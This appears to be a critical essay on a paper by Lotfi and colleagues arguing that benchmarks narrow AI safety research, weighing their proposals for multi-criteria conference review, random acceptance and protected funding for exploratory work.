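Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks helped to produce modern AI, but say that benchmarks only selected among ideas that other people had kept working on. Neural networks survived long periods out of favour because a few researchers continued to study them. The LSTM, an important neural network design, appeared in 1997 and attracted little attention for years before it powered widely used voice assistants. Safety research may not have a comparable stock of neglected ideas, in which case the past success of benchmarks is less of a reason to trust them there.

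This is a fair point about where ideas come from, but Lotfi and colleagues go too far when they say that past success on capability is no evidence about safety questions. Shared tests showed that many defences against adversarial examples didn't work and that some interpretability tools did no better than simple baselines, and both results are useful for safety.

Another objection is that the claim can't be refuted, because nobody can observe the ideas that were lost to benchmarks, and that all the neglected ideas Lotfi and colleagues cite eventually succeeded. They concede that they can't identify specific losses. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will turn out to be essential, and they point to evidence that AI research has become narrower. The comparison is a good reason to keep some variety, but it doesn't show how much to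 give up for it. The gem-hunting experiment by Hoelzemann and colleagues is better evidence that such losses can happen, because the experimenters knew what the players had missed.

Lotfi and colleagues also argue that the risks are unequal, since the field loses some efficiency if they are wrong but may be discarding what it most needs if they are right. However, the lost efficiency could matter a lot if powerful systems arrive soon, because money and people moved to open-ended research would not be available for auditing the next model.

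### Would plural evaluation help?

Lotfi and colleagues mainly propose that conferences judge papers on several separate criteria and accept the best on each. Suppose reviewers give one paper 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for benchmark results, and give another 7 for both. The second paper has the higher average, 7 to 6, but a conference that reserved some places for the most novel work could take both. They would also choose at random among papers of nearly equal quality, treat strong disagreement between reviewers as a possible sign of an important idea, and give exploratory work protected funding for a limited time.

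Judging papers in several ways is easy to try, and a small example from interpretability supports it. On the public leaderboard for circuits, a second score exposed the weakness of the method that led on the first. A drawback of judging papers in several ways is that researchers can also learn to write papers that look novel. Choosing papers at random has an extra benefit that Lotfi and colleagues could emphasize more. If conferences tracked the papers they accepted and rejected by lot, they could learn whether acceptance affects which lines of research survive.

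These proposals mostly address which ideas get a chance. They would do less for a tool such as the activation oracle, which already has plenty of attention and several scores, but still lacks a test that applies the same question to planted and natural behaviour on models large enough to matter. Creating one would be slow and fairly unoriginal work, and a reviewer looking for novelty might well reject it.
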